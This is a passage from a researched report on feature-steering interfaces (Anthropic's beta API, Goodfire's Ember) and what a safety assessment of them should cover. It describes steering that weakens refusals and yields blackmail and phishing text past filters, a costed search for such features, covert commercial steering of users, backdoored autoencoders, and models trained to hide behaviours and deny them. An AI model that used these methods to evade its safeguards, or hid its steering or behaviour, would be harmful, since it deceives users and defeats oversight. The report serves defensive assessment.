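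The test does not seem to have led to a public product. Anthropic (2024) listed new developer features such as prompt caching in its release notes that summer, but no steering API. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* release notes for November 2025 to June 2026 do not mention feature steering either. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a general release or an end to the test.

The published features came from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in July 2025, according to the AI Tools History Archive. If testers were steering that model, its retirement would have ended the beta in its original form. An autoencoder trained on one model's activations does not fit another model, so a company that sells feature steering has to build, label and test a new set of features whenever it replaces the model. This may be one reason Anthropic continued to steer newer Claude models in its own safety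 tests without offering the controls to customers.

### What developers could do with Ember

Goodfire began with a free demonstration in September 2024. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the demonstration, a chat window connected to Llama 3 8B. The software estimated which features had contributed most to a reply and let the user adjust them. It limited each feature to its highest recorded value in either direction, whereas Anthropic had set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum.

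On 23 December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a paid service for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire said its early users included Apollo Research, the Japanese company Rakuten, and Haize Labs, which tests AI systems for weaknesses. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, lists the price as $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger.

Goodfire's *Quickstart* guide lists three ways to find features. Developers could search the catalogue by meaning, or supply two contrasting sets of conversations and see which features distinguished them. They could also describe the behaviour they wanted in a sentence and let a tool called Auto Steer choose the features and strengths, without knowing what any feature represented.

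Ember could also make one feature depend on another. In Goodfire's example, the software turned up features for humour whenever the model talked like a pirate, and stopped the reply if the pirate features became too strong. Developers could save a set of changes as a small file and load it later. The service accepted requests in OpenAI's format, so an app written for OpenAI's models needed few changes to run on a steered Llama model.

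Some of the suggested uses were protective. Goodfire showed how to detect attack prompts and turn up refusal only when one was found, an earlier version of the idea behind the gate in REINS. Goodfire claimed that this greatly increased resistance to attacks without affecting performance, speed or cost. Contrary Research reports another example, in which developers turned down features for celebrities so that the model would not write about real people's lives. The altered model described Brad Pitt as "a human who designs and creates things".

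In *Why you should care about AI interpretability* (2025), Mark Bissell, a member of Goodfire's technical staff, demonstrated a privacy fix on stage. A Llama model agreed to keep his email address confidential, then revealed it as soon as he asked. After he raised a feature for sensitive information by about 60%, the model refused to disclose the address. The demonstration shows how a developer might look for a fix, but one reply to one question doesn't show how reliable the fix would be.

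Developers could also read features without changing them. Goodfire used three features to build a simple classifier for financial news that was right 75% of the time. According to Bissell, Rakuten used Ember to detect personal information in chatbot conversations. Such uses carry less risk than steering because they don't change the model's replies unless other software acts on the result.

### Removing harmful features

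In its safety policy for Ember, Goodfire described three safeguards. The first was to remove features associated with dangerous content, explicit material or malicious behaviour. This would have stopped a casual user from searching for "scam email" and strengthening the features it returned, and ordinary developers lost little.

Goodfire could only have removed features that it recognised as harmful. It wrote that it had filtered out "a significant portion" of the harmful features in the earlier demonstration, which implies that some remained. Goodfire also acknowledged that its automatic labelling worked poorly on many of the most influential features. Those features often fire on punctuation or on special tokens that mark parts of a conversation, and the labels described the tokens instead of what the features did. If Goodfire relied on these labels to decide what to remove, it could have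 overlooked some of the most influential features in its catalogue.

A correct label may also cover only part of what a feature represents. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, describes features that seemed precise but turned out to be much vaguer. For instance, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

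Another difficulty was that Goodfire often found several "echo" features that fired on similar inputs. Turning up just one was normally enough to strengthen a behaviour, so removing a harmful feature would have achieved little if an echo of it remained under a different label.

Removing a feature from the catalogue also prevents protective uses. Developers can no longer turn down a feature for malicious code, or use it to detect such code. The provider could instead let developers turn such features down but not up. Even that would not always be safe, because turning down a feature that fires on scams may make the model worse at recognising them.

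Goodfire's categories covered features for harmful subjects and behaviours but did not explicitly include those that support safeguards. Ember's example of resisting attacks required a refusal feature, so at least one was available. Goodfire did not say whether it limited such features to positive values. A provider that reviews its catalogue only for dangerous topics can easily miss the risk that developers could use negative values to weaken refusals, because a refusal feature looks like one of the safest in the list.

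### Filtering inputs and outputs

The second safeguard was a filter on what users sent and what the model wrote. It could catch failures that feature removal would miss, because a filter can detect instructions for a weapon regardless of which feature led the model to write them. It would also work if several harmless features combined to produce the harmful text.

Both safeguards failed in the case study by Korznikov and colleagues. No reviewer would have thought to remove the brand identity feature they used, and the filter evidently did not stop the model's blackmail and phishing messages. These are a few successful attempts, and the researchers did not report how many others the filter blocked.

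Filters are worse at catching replies that are harmful only because they are wrong or one-sided. For example, a filter would have had to check the facts to catch the quotations that Tam's steered model invented. Flattery and political slant are even harder to catch, because they may be visible only across many conversations.

Developers using Ember sent their steering settings with each request, which gave Goodfire information that an ordinary content filter lacks. Goodfire could have rerun some requests without steering and compared the replies. This would have revealed a change in political answers even if every reply was acceptable on its own, but it would have taken extra computing time. Goodfire described only monitoring and filtering the text.

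Ember's rate limits would not have prevented a systematic search for features that weaken refusals. According to Contrary Research, each organisation could process 50,000 tokens a minute. At about 500 tokens per request, it could test one feature on 100 requests every minute, for less than two cents on the smaller model. Testing 1,000 features would take about 17 hours and cost $17.50. An outsider who did this would have sent the service 100,000 harmful requests, which a working filter should detect. At these rates, Goodfire could have afforded to test a large part of its own catalogue.

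### Access to the removed features

The third safeguard let safety researchers request access to the features that Goodfire had removed. Goodfire promised to evaluate these requests carefully but did not publish its criteria. Allowing such requests made Ember more useful for research than a blanket ban would have, because researchers have to study harmful features to find out how dangerous they are. It also let outsiders approved by Goodfire check the filtering for mistakes.

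Judging by Anthropic's form, Goodfire was more open to adversarial testing than Anthropic was. Goodfire worked with Haize Labs on using steering to provoke unwanted behaviour, and presented this as one of its most promising applications.

Approving people one by one depends on judging their intentions, and it works only while they can't get what they want elsewhere. Ember's provider was the only source for less than three weeks.

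### The same autoencoders as a free download

On 10 January 2025, Goodfire released the autoencoders behind Ember for anyone to download. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* does not mention leaving out any features. Meta had already released the Llama models, so anyone with suitable hardware could steer with the same features as Ember's customers, without filters, usage limits or a record of what they did.

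Goodfire had already planned this release when it launched Ember. It had good reason to release the autoencoders, because outside researchers need them to check a company's claims about its features, and few could afford to train their own. Anyone with the Llama models could already steer them with contrastive vectors, which limited the risk the release added.

Goodfire tested how well the released autoencoders could steer models towards behaviours such as talking like a pirate or sounding melancholy. Another model scored how coherent the behaviour was and how relevant the reply was to the task. The announcement reports no test of whether the steered models still refused harmful requests.

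Hosts of public research tools have the same limited control. Neuronpedia's operators can hide a feature, narrow a slider's range or close the site, but none of this affects copies of the Gemma 2 autoencoders that people have already downloaded.

Safeguards on an interface to an open model therefore mainly stop casual misuse. They matter more for Llama 3.3 70B than for the 8B model, because few people own the hardware to run it, and renting that hardware takes money and some skill. Outsiders can't run a closed model like Claude themselves, so a mistake in the safeguards would matter much more.

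### When someone else has steered the model

Ember's safeguards were meant to stop developers from producing harmful content. They offered much less protection to a developer's customers, who might talk to a steered model without knowing it. None of the three safeguards required developers to tell customers about the steering.

A developer could, for example, exploit this to advertise without disclosing it. At the 2025 conference where he showed the privacy fix, Bissell asked a Llama model which drinks go well with pizza. The model began by introducing popular drinks in general terms. When it moved on to soft drinks, a feature for beverages became active, and the software inserted an instruction telling the model that it was an assistant for the Coca-Cola Company and should recommend the company's drinks. The model then recommended Coca-Cola as a classic choice with pizza. The reply appeared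 as one continuous answer, with no sign of the change.

In this demonstration, Bissell's software used a feature to detect the topic, not to steer the model, and the promotion came from a prompt. Strad, who described the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same account. Contrary Research reports a similar example in Goodfire's materials, in which a feature for the Coca-Cola brand interrupted the reply so that the software could add information about a brand partnership before continuing. Both are illustrations, not evidence that a company has advertised to real users this way. Bissell did not show what the model would have recommended without the prompt.

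Even without steering, this method would be harder to detect than an ordinary hidden prompt. The instruction is added only when the topic comes up, so an auditor who reads the prompt at the start of a conversation will not find it. The trigger also need not be a product. In principle, though nobody has reported testing this, an operator could use a feature for financial worry to decide when to recommend a loan, and the user would see the advertisement when they were least able to judge it.

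If the operator keeps records, an investigator can read an inserted prompt. If the operator steered the model directly, the records might contain only a feature number and a strength. Asking the model might not reveal the steering either, as Golden Gate Claude's denial of its obsession suggests.

Golden Gate Claude readily recommended the bridge, which suggests that steering could be used to promote a product. But its preference was too obvious to sell a product effectively, and in the Eiffel Tower experiments, prompting a model to mention something worked far better than steering it. An advertiser who wanted persuasive text would probably use a prompt, and would have reason to prefer steering mainly if concealment mattered more than quality.

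Steering might also make a model favour a brand without anyone intending it. When Siu and colleagues steered models to remove refusal, the category that changed most was social behaviours, which included brand preference. A developer might not notice such a bias and so could not disclose it.

Feature removal and content filters would do little about this, because a soft drink feature and a recommendation to have a soft drink are both harmless. The harm comes from the user's false belief that the advice is impartial. Anthropic's ban on customer-facing use would have prevented that harm if testers obeyed it. Anthropic's public demonstration avoided the problem because visitors chose to talk to the steered model.

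### Steering products in 2026

In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its 2024 research post saying that its "SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." Goodfire gave no reason in the notice. Software companies call a product "deprecated" when they have stopped supporting it, sometimes before they switch it off. The written version of Bissell's talk now describes Ember's tools as historical.

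In the same month, Goodfire announced a $150 million funding round, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, for work on using interpretability to help design models. A change of strategy is therefore a plausible reason for the withdrawal, but cost, weak demand or concern about misuse could also have contributed. The withdrawal ended access through Goodfire's service but did not affect autoencoders that people had already downloaded.

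Goodfire's next product, Silico, is for companies that train or fine-tune their own models. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, it helps them find the causes of a model's failures and shape its behaviour. Companies must request access. These customers typically control their models' parameters already, so Silico gives them better tools but not the kind of new access that Anthropic gave its testers. The product page does not specify whether they can steer individual features while a model runs.

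It is less clear what smaller companies are selling. In 2025, Contrary Research named two start-ups with related products, Tilde and Wisent. Tilde had released a tool for controlling models with sparse autoencoders a week before Goodfire announced Ember, but had since shifted to infrastructure for training interpretability tools. Wisent sold a service based on contrastive vectors, which is activation steering but not feature steering in the strict sense. According to Contrary Research, Wisent's customers could put a new vector into production within minutes, which is too little time to test it for side effects. Anthropic had forbidden its testers to use steering in production at all.

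By mid-2026, neither Anthropic nor Goodfire appeared to offer a general-purpose feature-steering API. Free tools were still spreading, and new autoencoders for Qwen models came out that year. A developer is now more likely to steer features on a downloaded model, where no provider reviews the features or sees the replies.

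## What a safety assessment of a steering interface should cover

A company that wants to offer feature steering has few precedents. Anthropic and Goodfire both built safeguards into their interfaces, but neither appears to have published tests of whether the steered models still refused harmful requests. The experiments on other models suggest what a safety assessment should include.

### Who steers and who bears the harm

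The cases differ in who controls the steering, how much they can change and who suffers if something goes wrong.

| Case | Who steers | What they can change | Behaviour affected | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | Anthropic | One feature at a fixed strength | Subject of the replies | Visitors who chose to try it |
| Anthropic's beta API | Selected developers | A subset of Claude's features | Unpublished | Mainly the testers, if they obeyed the ban on apps for customers |
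| Ember | Paying developers | A catalogue without the features Goodfire judged harmful | Style, privacy, refusal | Developers' customers and targets of harmful text |
| Downloaded model and autoencoder | Anyone | Every feature | Any, including refusal | Victims of fraud or abuse |
| Steering towards JSON or fewer needless refusals | A product's developer | One vector that users cannot reach | Format, resistance to attacks | People harmed by attackers who only send text |
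| Hidden political or commercial steering | An operator | Settings that users cannot see | Opinions, recommendations | Users |
| Suppressing awareness of a test | An evaluator | Activations in invented scenarios | Misconduct | Nobody directly, but the public if the evaluator draws the wrong conclusion |

Most of these cases harm someone other than the person steering. Vetting developers, as Anthropic did, helps only when the person steering intends harm. Testing can catch cases where a careful developer accidentally damages a model's refusals, but hidden steering by an operator calls for disclosure.

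Steering can help evaluators find behaviours that a model hides. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a trial on AuditBench, a benchmark of models that researchers have trained to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. An automated investigator tries to find out what each model is hiding. On two groups of models based on Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded in about 42–44% of cases without steering, and in 83–91% when it could steer the models towards honesty with a new tool. With the benchmark's original honesty tool it succeeded in 35–39%, so steering with a poor vector may be worse than not steering. These rates are for planted behaviours and may not carry over to faults that arise by accident. Still, the result is a reason to let evaluators steer a model even if customers cannot.

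### What steering adds to other kinds of access

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of guidelines for developers, recommends measuring a model's marginal risk, meaning the additional or novel risk of misuse it introduces compared with the tools malicious actors already have. For a steering interface, the comparison is with prompting the model, fine-tuning it, and running a copy of it.

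Steering arguably adds little to what people can already do by prompting a model or changing its parameters. Prompts changed Claude 3 Sonnet's political answers more than any feature did within the safe range, and people who have a model's parameters can already alter it as they like. Fine-tuning also weakens refusals easily, even by accident, so someone who can fine-tune a model may not need to steer it. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained Qwen 2.5 32B to report when someone was steering it, using training data that was half ordinary instructions. After this training, the model's compliance with 100 harmful requests rose from 1% to 23% without any steering.

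The opposing argument is that steering takes less money and skill than fine-tuning. Ember's customers could describe a behaviour in a sentence and let the software choose the features, without assembling training data. They could also try a new setting with every request, whereas each attempt at fine-tuning requires a separate training run. A provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples for obvious signs of misuse, but a steering request may contain only a feature number and a strength.

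Each argument is right about a different group of users. An interface to an open model mainly saves users work, while an interface to a closed one gives customers new access, which they can combine with attack prompts. It is less clear how much steering adds for a customer who can already fine-tune a closed model through an API.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that red teams, which deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, determine the minimum level of access they need to reach a harmful goal. A provider could test a steering interface this way by giving comparable teams the same time and goal, and letting one use prompts, another fine-tune and a third steer. If the steering team succeeded sooner or more often, the interface would add risk even though attackers could already use prompts or fine-tuning.

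### Official guidance on altered models

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does not mention steering. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Commission released the code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category based on the capabilities of the most advanced models. It might therefore not cover a company that sells steering for a small open model.

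Several provisions of the Code could nevertheless apply to a steering interface:

- It treats versions of a model with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as versions of the same model, but does not specify whether a steered model is one of them.
- Providers must update their safety report if a change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or use materially undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. If they make the change deliberately and put it on the market, they must finish the update first.
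- Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, with fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) as examples.
- Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it.
- Evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, including its activations where appropriate.

The fourth provision suggests that if customers can steer a model, its evaluators should steer it too. The fifth is ambiguous, because access to activations could mean permission to read them but not to change them.

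The American guidelines are also voluntary, according to NIST, the standards agency that housed the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The main text of the institute's second public draft, published in January 2025, does not mention steering either. The closest parallel is its advice on fine-tuning through an API. The institute warns that such fine-tuning can let users reduce how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and advises developers to consider when to allow it.

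An assessment that followed either document closely would still have gaps. The American draft covers deliberate misuse that threatens public safety and explicitly excludes accidental harms. It would apply if a criminal used steering to write malware, but not if a feature biased a hiring assistant without anyone noticing. The Code includes discrimination among the tendencies that can contribute to systemic risk, but a risk counts as systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market.

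The table shows whether companies, researchers or official bodies have already published or practised each part of an assessment. The last column contains inferences from the cases.

| Item | Published practice | Inference from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Features, signs, strengths and combinations | Goodfire removed harmful features and capped strengths in its free demonstration | Approve each sign separately and limit combinations |
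| Refusal and misuse | The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends red-teaming at each level of access | Repeat the tests across the permitted steering settings |
| Off-target effects | Researchers have built the SteeringSafety benchmark | Test each feature before offering it |
| Capability loss | Researchers commonly use exam questions and measures of text quality | Add longer tasks from the intended use |
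| Random-direction controls | Anthropic used random features, and *SteerCheck* compares three kinds of control | Use the results to decide whether to limit features or strengths |
| Coverage | Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 features | Report how many harmful settings the tests could have missed |
| Long conversations and tool use | The European Commission's Code requires tests that match the expected use | Check whole tasks under steering |
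| Filters | Goodfire filtered inputs and outputs | Run the filter on a model that nobody is steering |
| Logging and withdrawal | Anthropic reserved the right to monitor testers and revoke access | Record the steering settings with every reply |
| Disclosure | Anthropic labelled its public demonstration | Require developers to tell their customers |

### Limiting features and strengths

A provider should decide separately whether users may turn each feature up and whether they may turn it down. It would make sense to allow only increases to a refusal feature and only decreases to a malicious-code feature. The provider should still test the permitted direction, because steering can damage other abilities, as it did with Phi-3 Mini's arithmetic.

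Strength limits are harder to set, because a cap based on a feature's highest recorded value, like Goodfire's, can have very different effects in different models. *SteerCheck* instead adjusts the strength of each vector until all of them change the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount. It measures the change in the probabilities of the next token with KL divergence, averaged over 16 tokens. For small changes, the average is approximately

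κ ≈ ½ α² dᵀFd

Here d is the steering direction, α is its strength, and F is a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's output is to steering in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can give very different values of κ, so a limit on length alone would permit much more disruption in some directions than in others.

A limit on κ restrains general disruption, but does not reliably prevent a well-aimed push. If s is the score for some behaviour and ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest, the effect of steering is approximately

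Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (d · ∇s) / √(dᵀFd)

At a fixed κ, the effect depends on how closely the direction points along ∇s. In one test on Qwen3-14B, a contrastive vector against sycophancy raised the model's preference for truthful answers by 4.23 on the test's scale, while 95% of random directions with the same κ raised it by less than 2.35. Because the effect grows with the square root of κ, a provider must reduce κ to a quarter to halve the effect. A provider could limit κ to prevent gibberish, but would still need to test whether the permitted settings weaken refusals.

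Several weak settings can also combine to produce a strong effect. Suppressing three features at once in a small Qwen model ruined its recipes, although suppressing any one of them did not. The limit should therefore apply to the combined change, and users should only be able to combine features that the provider has tested together.

### Testing the steered model

Refusal tests should include attack prompts, because tests with plain requests missed most of the damage from steering in several open models. The tests should also cover the whole permitted range of steering strengths, since the maximum is not always the most dangerous.

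The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving a red team at least as much information as an attacker would have, and considering whether to waive terms of service for the team's work. It also recommends a policy that protects outside researchers who act in good faith. A future provider could exempt approved researchers from a ban like Anthropic's on bypassing the model's safeguards, while keeping the ban for ordinary developers.

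If another model grades the replies, the provider should compare its grades with those of people. *SteerCheck* did this with three human raters, and its automatic judge failed, scoring 0.562 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy that gives every category of answer equal weight. The human ratings supported the claim that steering corrected factual errors for a DeepSeek model but not for a Qwen model. A provider that relied on this judge alone could not have trusted its conclusion about either model.

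SteeringSafety lists off-target effects that an assessment can check, from political answers to brand preference. Its harmful requests do not include attack prompts, so the refusal tests are still needed. A provider should add effects that matter for its customers. For example, a bank that steers a chatbot towards friendliness might check whether the chatbot also recommends more loans.

*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) uses MMLU and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to detect capability loss. Both require little enough compute to run on many settings. They are less useful for finding problems in longer work, because steering can damage arithmetic more than exam answers, as it did in Phi-3 Mini.

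### Choosing a fair control

A provider that finds a harmful feature needs to know whether the feature itself causes the harm or whether steering in any direction at that strength would. If the feature is the cause, the provider can remove it. Otherwise, it has to lower the permitted strength for the whole catalogue.

The usual control is a random direction, but this is often too easy to beat. *SteerCheck* compared its vector against sycophancy with 960 others at the same κ, divided equally among three kinds:

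| Control | How researchers make it | Controls with a larger effect than the vector | Controls with a cosine similarity to the vector of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Choose any direction in activation space | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Direction of ordinary variation | Choose a direction within the eight along which activations vary most | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Randomised signs | Randomly swap the positive and negative texts in each pair | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

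The random directions were nearly perpendicular to the original vector, so beating them showed only that it did more than an arbitrary push. The vectors with randomised signs were much harder to beat, and on average the original did not pass the test against them at the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. However, the four sign-randomised vectors that had a larger effect than the original all had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. They were nearly copies of it, so their larger effect is weak evidence that its label is wrong.

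The overlap arises from the way researchers build these controls. If dᵢ is the difference in activations for the i-th pair of texts and u is the average direction, the typical size of the cosine similarity is approximately

A = √[mean of (dᵢ · u)²] / √[mean of ‖dᵢ‖²]

A is close to 1 when every pair differs mainly along the same line, and close to 0 when the pairs differ in many unrelated ways. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples does not solve the problem. In the Qwen3-14B test, A was 0.606 and the measured spread of similarities was 0.577. It was at least 0.44 in all 21 combinations of data and layer examined.

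They recommend publishing these similarities, which take little computation, alongside the result. A vector for continuing an English text in French passed all their tests in both Qwen and DeepSeek models. This evidence comes from contrastive vectors. SAE features have no text pairs whose signs can be randomised, so a provider would need a different close control, such as features that fire equally often on the same texts.

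### How many features a sample can clear

Suppose an interface offers 30,000 features. The provider tests 300 of them at random and finds that none weakens the model's refusals. If p is the share of features that would fail the test, the probability of finding no failures is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest share that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

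The provider can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the features fail. About 300 features could still fail, which is as many as the provider tested. To be equally confident that no feature fails, it would have to test 95% of the catalogue.

The calculation also assumes that the test always recognises a harmful feature. With only ten requests per feature, the provider would have about a 42% chance of catching a feature that breaks refusals on 5 of 100 requests. The same clean result would then be compatible with about 2.4% of the features, or more than 700, being of this kind.

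A sample with no failures would also be surprising. At the rate that Korznikov and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, about 106 of 300 sampled features would break refusals on at least five of 100 requests. A better-defended model might have far fewer such features, but a provider that finds none should first check whether its test is sensitive enough to detect them.

An assessment can test every feature individually instead of relying on a sample. Testing 30,000 features in both directions at five strengths, with 100 requests per setting, would take 30 million requests. At Ember's prices and 500 tokens per request, that would cost about $5,250 for the smaller Llama model, or $28,500 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Grading the replies and adding attack prompts would add to the cost, but a company that sells steering could probably afford it.

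Pairs are a different matter. The number of pairs among 30,000 features is

30,000 × 29,999 / 2 ≈ 450 million

Testing each pair once on the smaller model would cost nearly $8 million. Testing four combinations of signs and five strengths for each feature would multiply that by 100. Even if a sample of 300 pairs showed no failures, about 4.5 million pairs could still fail. Real catalogues can have more than 30,000 features. Morise trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which gives more than two billion pairs.

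Random sampling shows how steering behaves in typical settings, but an attacker will look for the worst ones. The provider should therefore add a targeted search to its random sample. A sensible place to start is with features that individually change whether the model refuses requests, although features that seem harmless alone can also be harmful in combination.

The simplest solution is to offer fewer features. Fifty features form only 1,225 pairs, and testing them at the same signs and strengths would cost about $2,100 on the smaller model. Allowing any three of the fifty at once would raise the cost to about $340,000. A provider that kept the list short and allowed only two features per request could test every permitted combination, at least at a fixed set of strengths. Developers would lose the chance to explore thousands of concepts, which was much of Ember's appeal, but researchers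 could still have the full catalogue under closer supervision.

### Long conversations and tools

Most steering experiments score a single, often short, reply. Developers now use models for tasks with many steps, such as searching files, running code and sending messages. The European Commission's Code requires evaluations to match how a model is expected to be used, including its access to tools.

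Small failures matter more in long tasks. If steering gave a model a 1% chance of a harmful mistake at each step, and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 steps would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Real mistakes are not independent, since a model that makes one may notice and recover, or may build on it. The number still shows why a low failure rate on single replies is weak evidence that an agent will rarely fail.

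Steering can also affect how a model processes its input. Anthropic's method altered the activations at every input token, which for an agent would include search results and error messages. A developer who suppressed a feature for code errors to make a model sound less critical might cause it to miss a failed test. Steering can also influence later replies after someone switches it off, because the earlier steered replies remain in the model's input. An assessment should check both effects by running whole tasks with steering on, off, and switched off partway.

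Few of the experiments come close to showing how an ordinary steered product would behave over a day's work. O'Brien and colleagues tested attacks over several turns. Anthropic ran long automated audits and scenarios where Claude could delete files, while suppressing Claude's awareness of being evaluated. Neither set of tests shows how such a product would behave in a full day of ordinary use.

### Tampering and detection

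*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) found that a maliciously altered autoencoder can change a language model's behaviour even when the model itself is unaltered. A provider should therefore verify where its feature dictionary came from and test the model with the dictionary in use.

It would also help if a model could detect when someone was steering it, because users could then ask it directly and providers could treat its answer as a warning. To test whether models can learn this, Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven open models on 500 concepts, sometimes adding a concept's vector to the activations and sometimes leaving the activations unchanged. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the models reported steering when there was none.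 Before training, the models detected at most about 8% of the vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa note that earlier tests on Claude models also found low reliability.

The trained models recognised only certain kinds of vector. Gemma 2 9B detected most vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the contrastive vectors in its training, but at most 9% of those from methods that produced quite different directions. It almost never reported random noise. A direction that weakens refusals through general disruption could therefore go unreported. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did not test SAE features.

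Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. In five models, steering towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training than before. One reason is that strong steering had made the original models incoherent, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Fluent errors are harder for users to notice. The training also made some models worse at other tasks. Gemma's score on school arithmetic fell from 82.8% to 13%, although reducing the effect of the training by a tenth raised it to 33.2% without making detection worse.

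A provider doesn't need a model to report that it is being steered, because the provider's own servers apply the steering. Outside auditors and users would benefit most from detection, but an operator who wanted to hide the steering would have no reason to choose a model trained to report it. Self-reports are therefore a poor substitute for records and disclosure. Evaluators should also consider that future models may detect steering during a test, which would complicate using it to suppress their awareness of being evaluated.

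### Filters, records and withdrawal

Goodfire filtered what users sent and what the model wrote, and both official documents list such filtering as a safeguard. Neither requires the filter to be independent of the steered model. It should be, because steering can damage a model's judgement as well as its replies, as Anthropic's experiment with the code-error feature showed. A model steered into writing a scam email might fail to recognise it as a scam if it checks its work under the same steering. A separate, unsteered model would avoid this problem, although it could still miss false or one-sided answers.

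The provider should record the features, signs and strengths used for every reply. The European Commission's Code requires a root cause analysis after a serious incident, including the inputs and any failure of the safeguards. If the records contain only the prompt and the reply, an investigator may be unable to reproduce what happened. The Code also requires companies to keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years. A feature number will be meaningless after that time unless the provider has also kept the dictionary and model version it belonged to.

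These records do not protect customers who don't know that the model is steered. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation gives particular weight to cases in which people are "unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence". It addresses manipulation on a large scale or of powerful decision-makers, so it would not cover every chatbot steered to favour a soft drink. A provider could go further and require developers to disclose any steering that affects opinions, recommendations or safety. A notice that mentions only "customised behaviour" would not help a user judge whether the advice is impartial.

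Finally, the provider needs a way to withdraw a feature quickly. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends planning how to respond to misuse and, where necessary, reducing access or returning to an earlier version. It also warns that developers can do very little to undo a release once a model's parameters are widely available. Starting with a small group of developers, as Anthropic did, gives the provider more time to find problems while withdrawal is still effective.

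Withdrawing a steering feature also has risks, because some developers will rely on it for protection. For example, if a provider removed the feature behind Bissell's privacy fix, a product built on it could begin to reveal private data again. Developers should test their products with steering switched off. Providers should be able to disable a dangerous setting by refusing requests that use it, instead of silently running the model without it.
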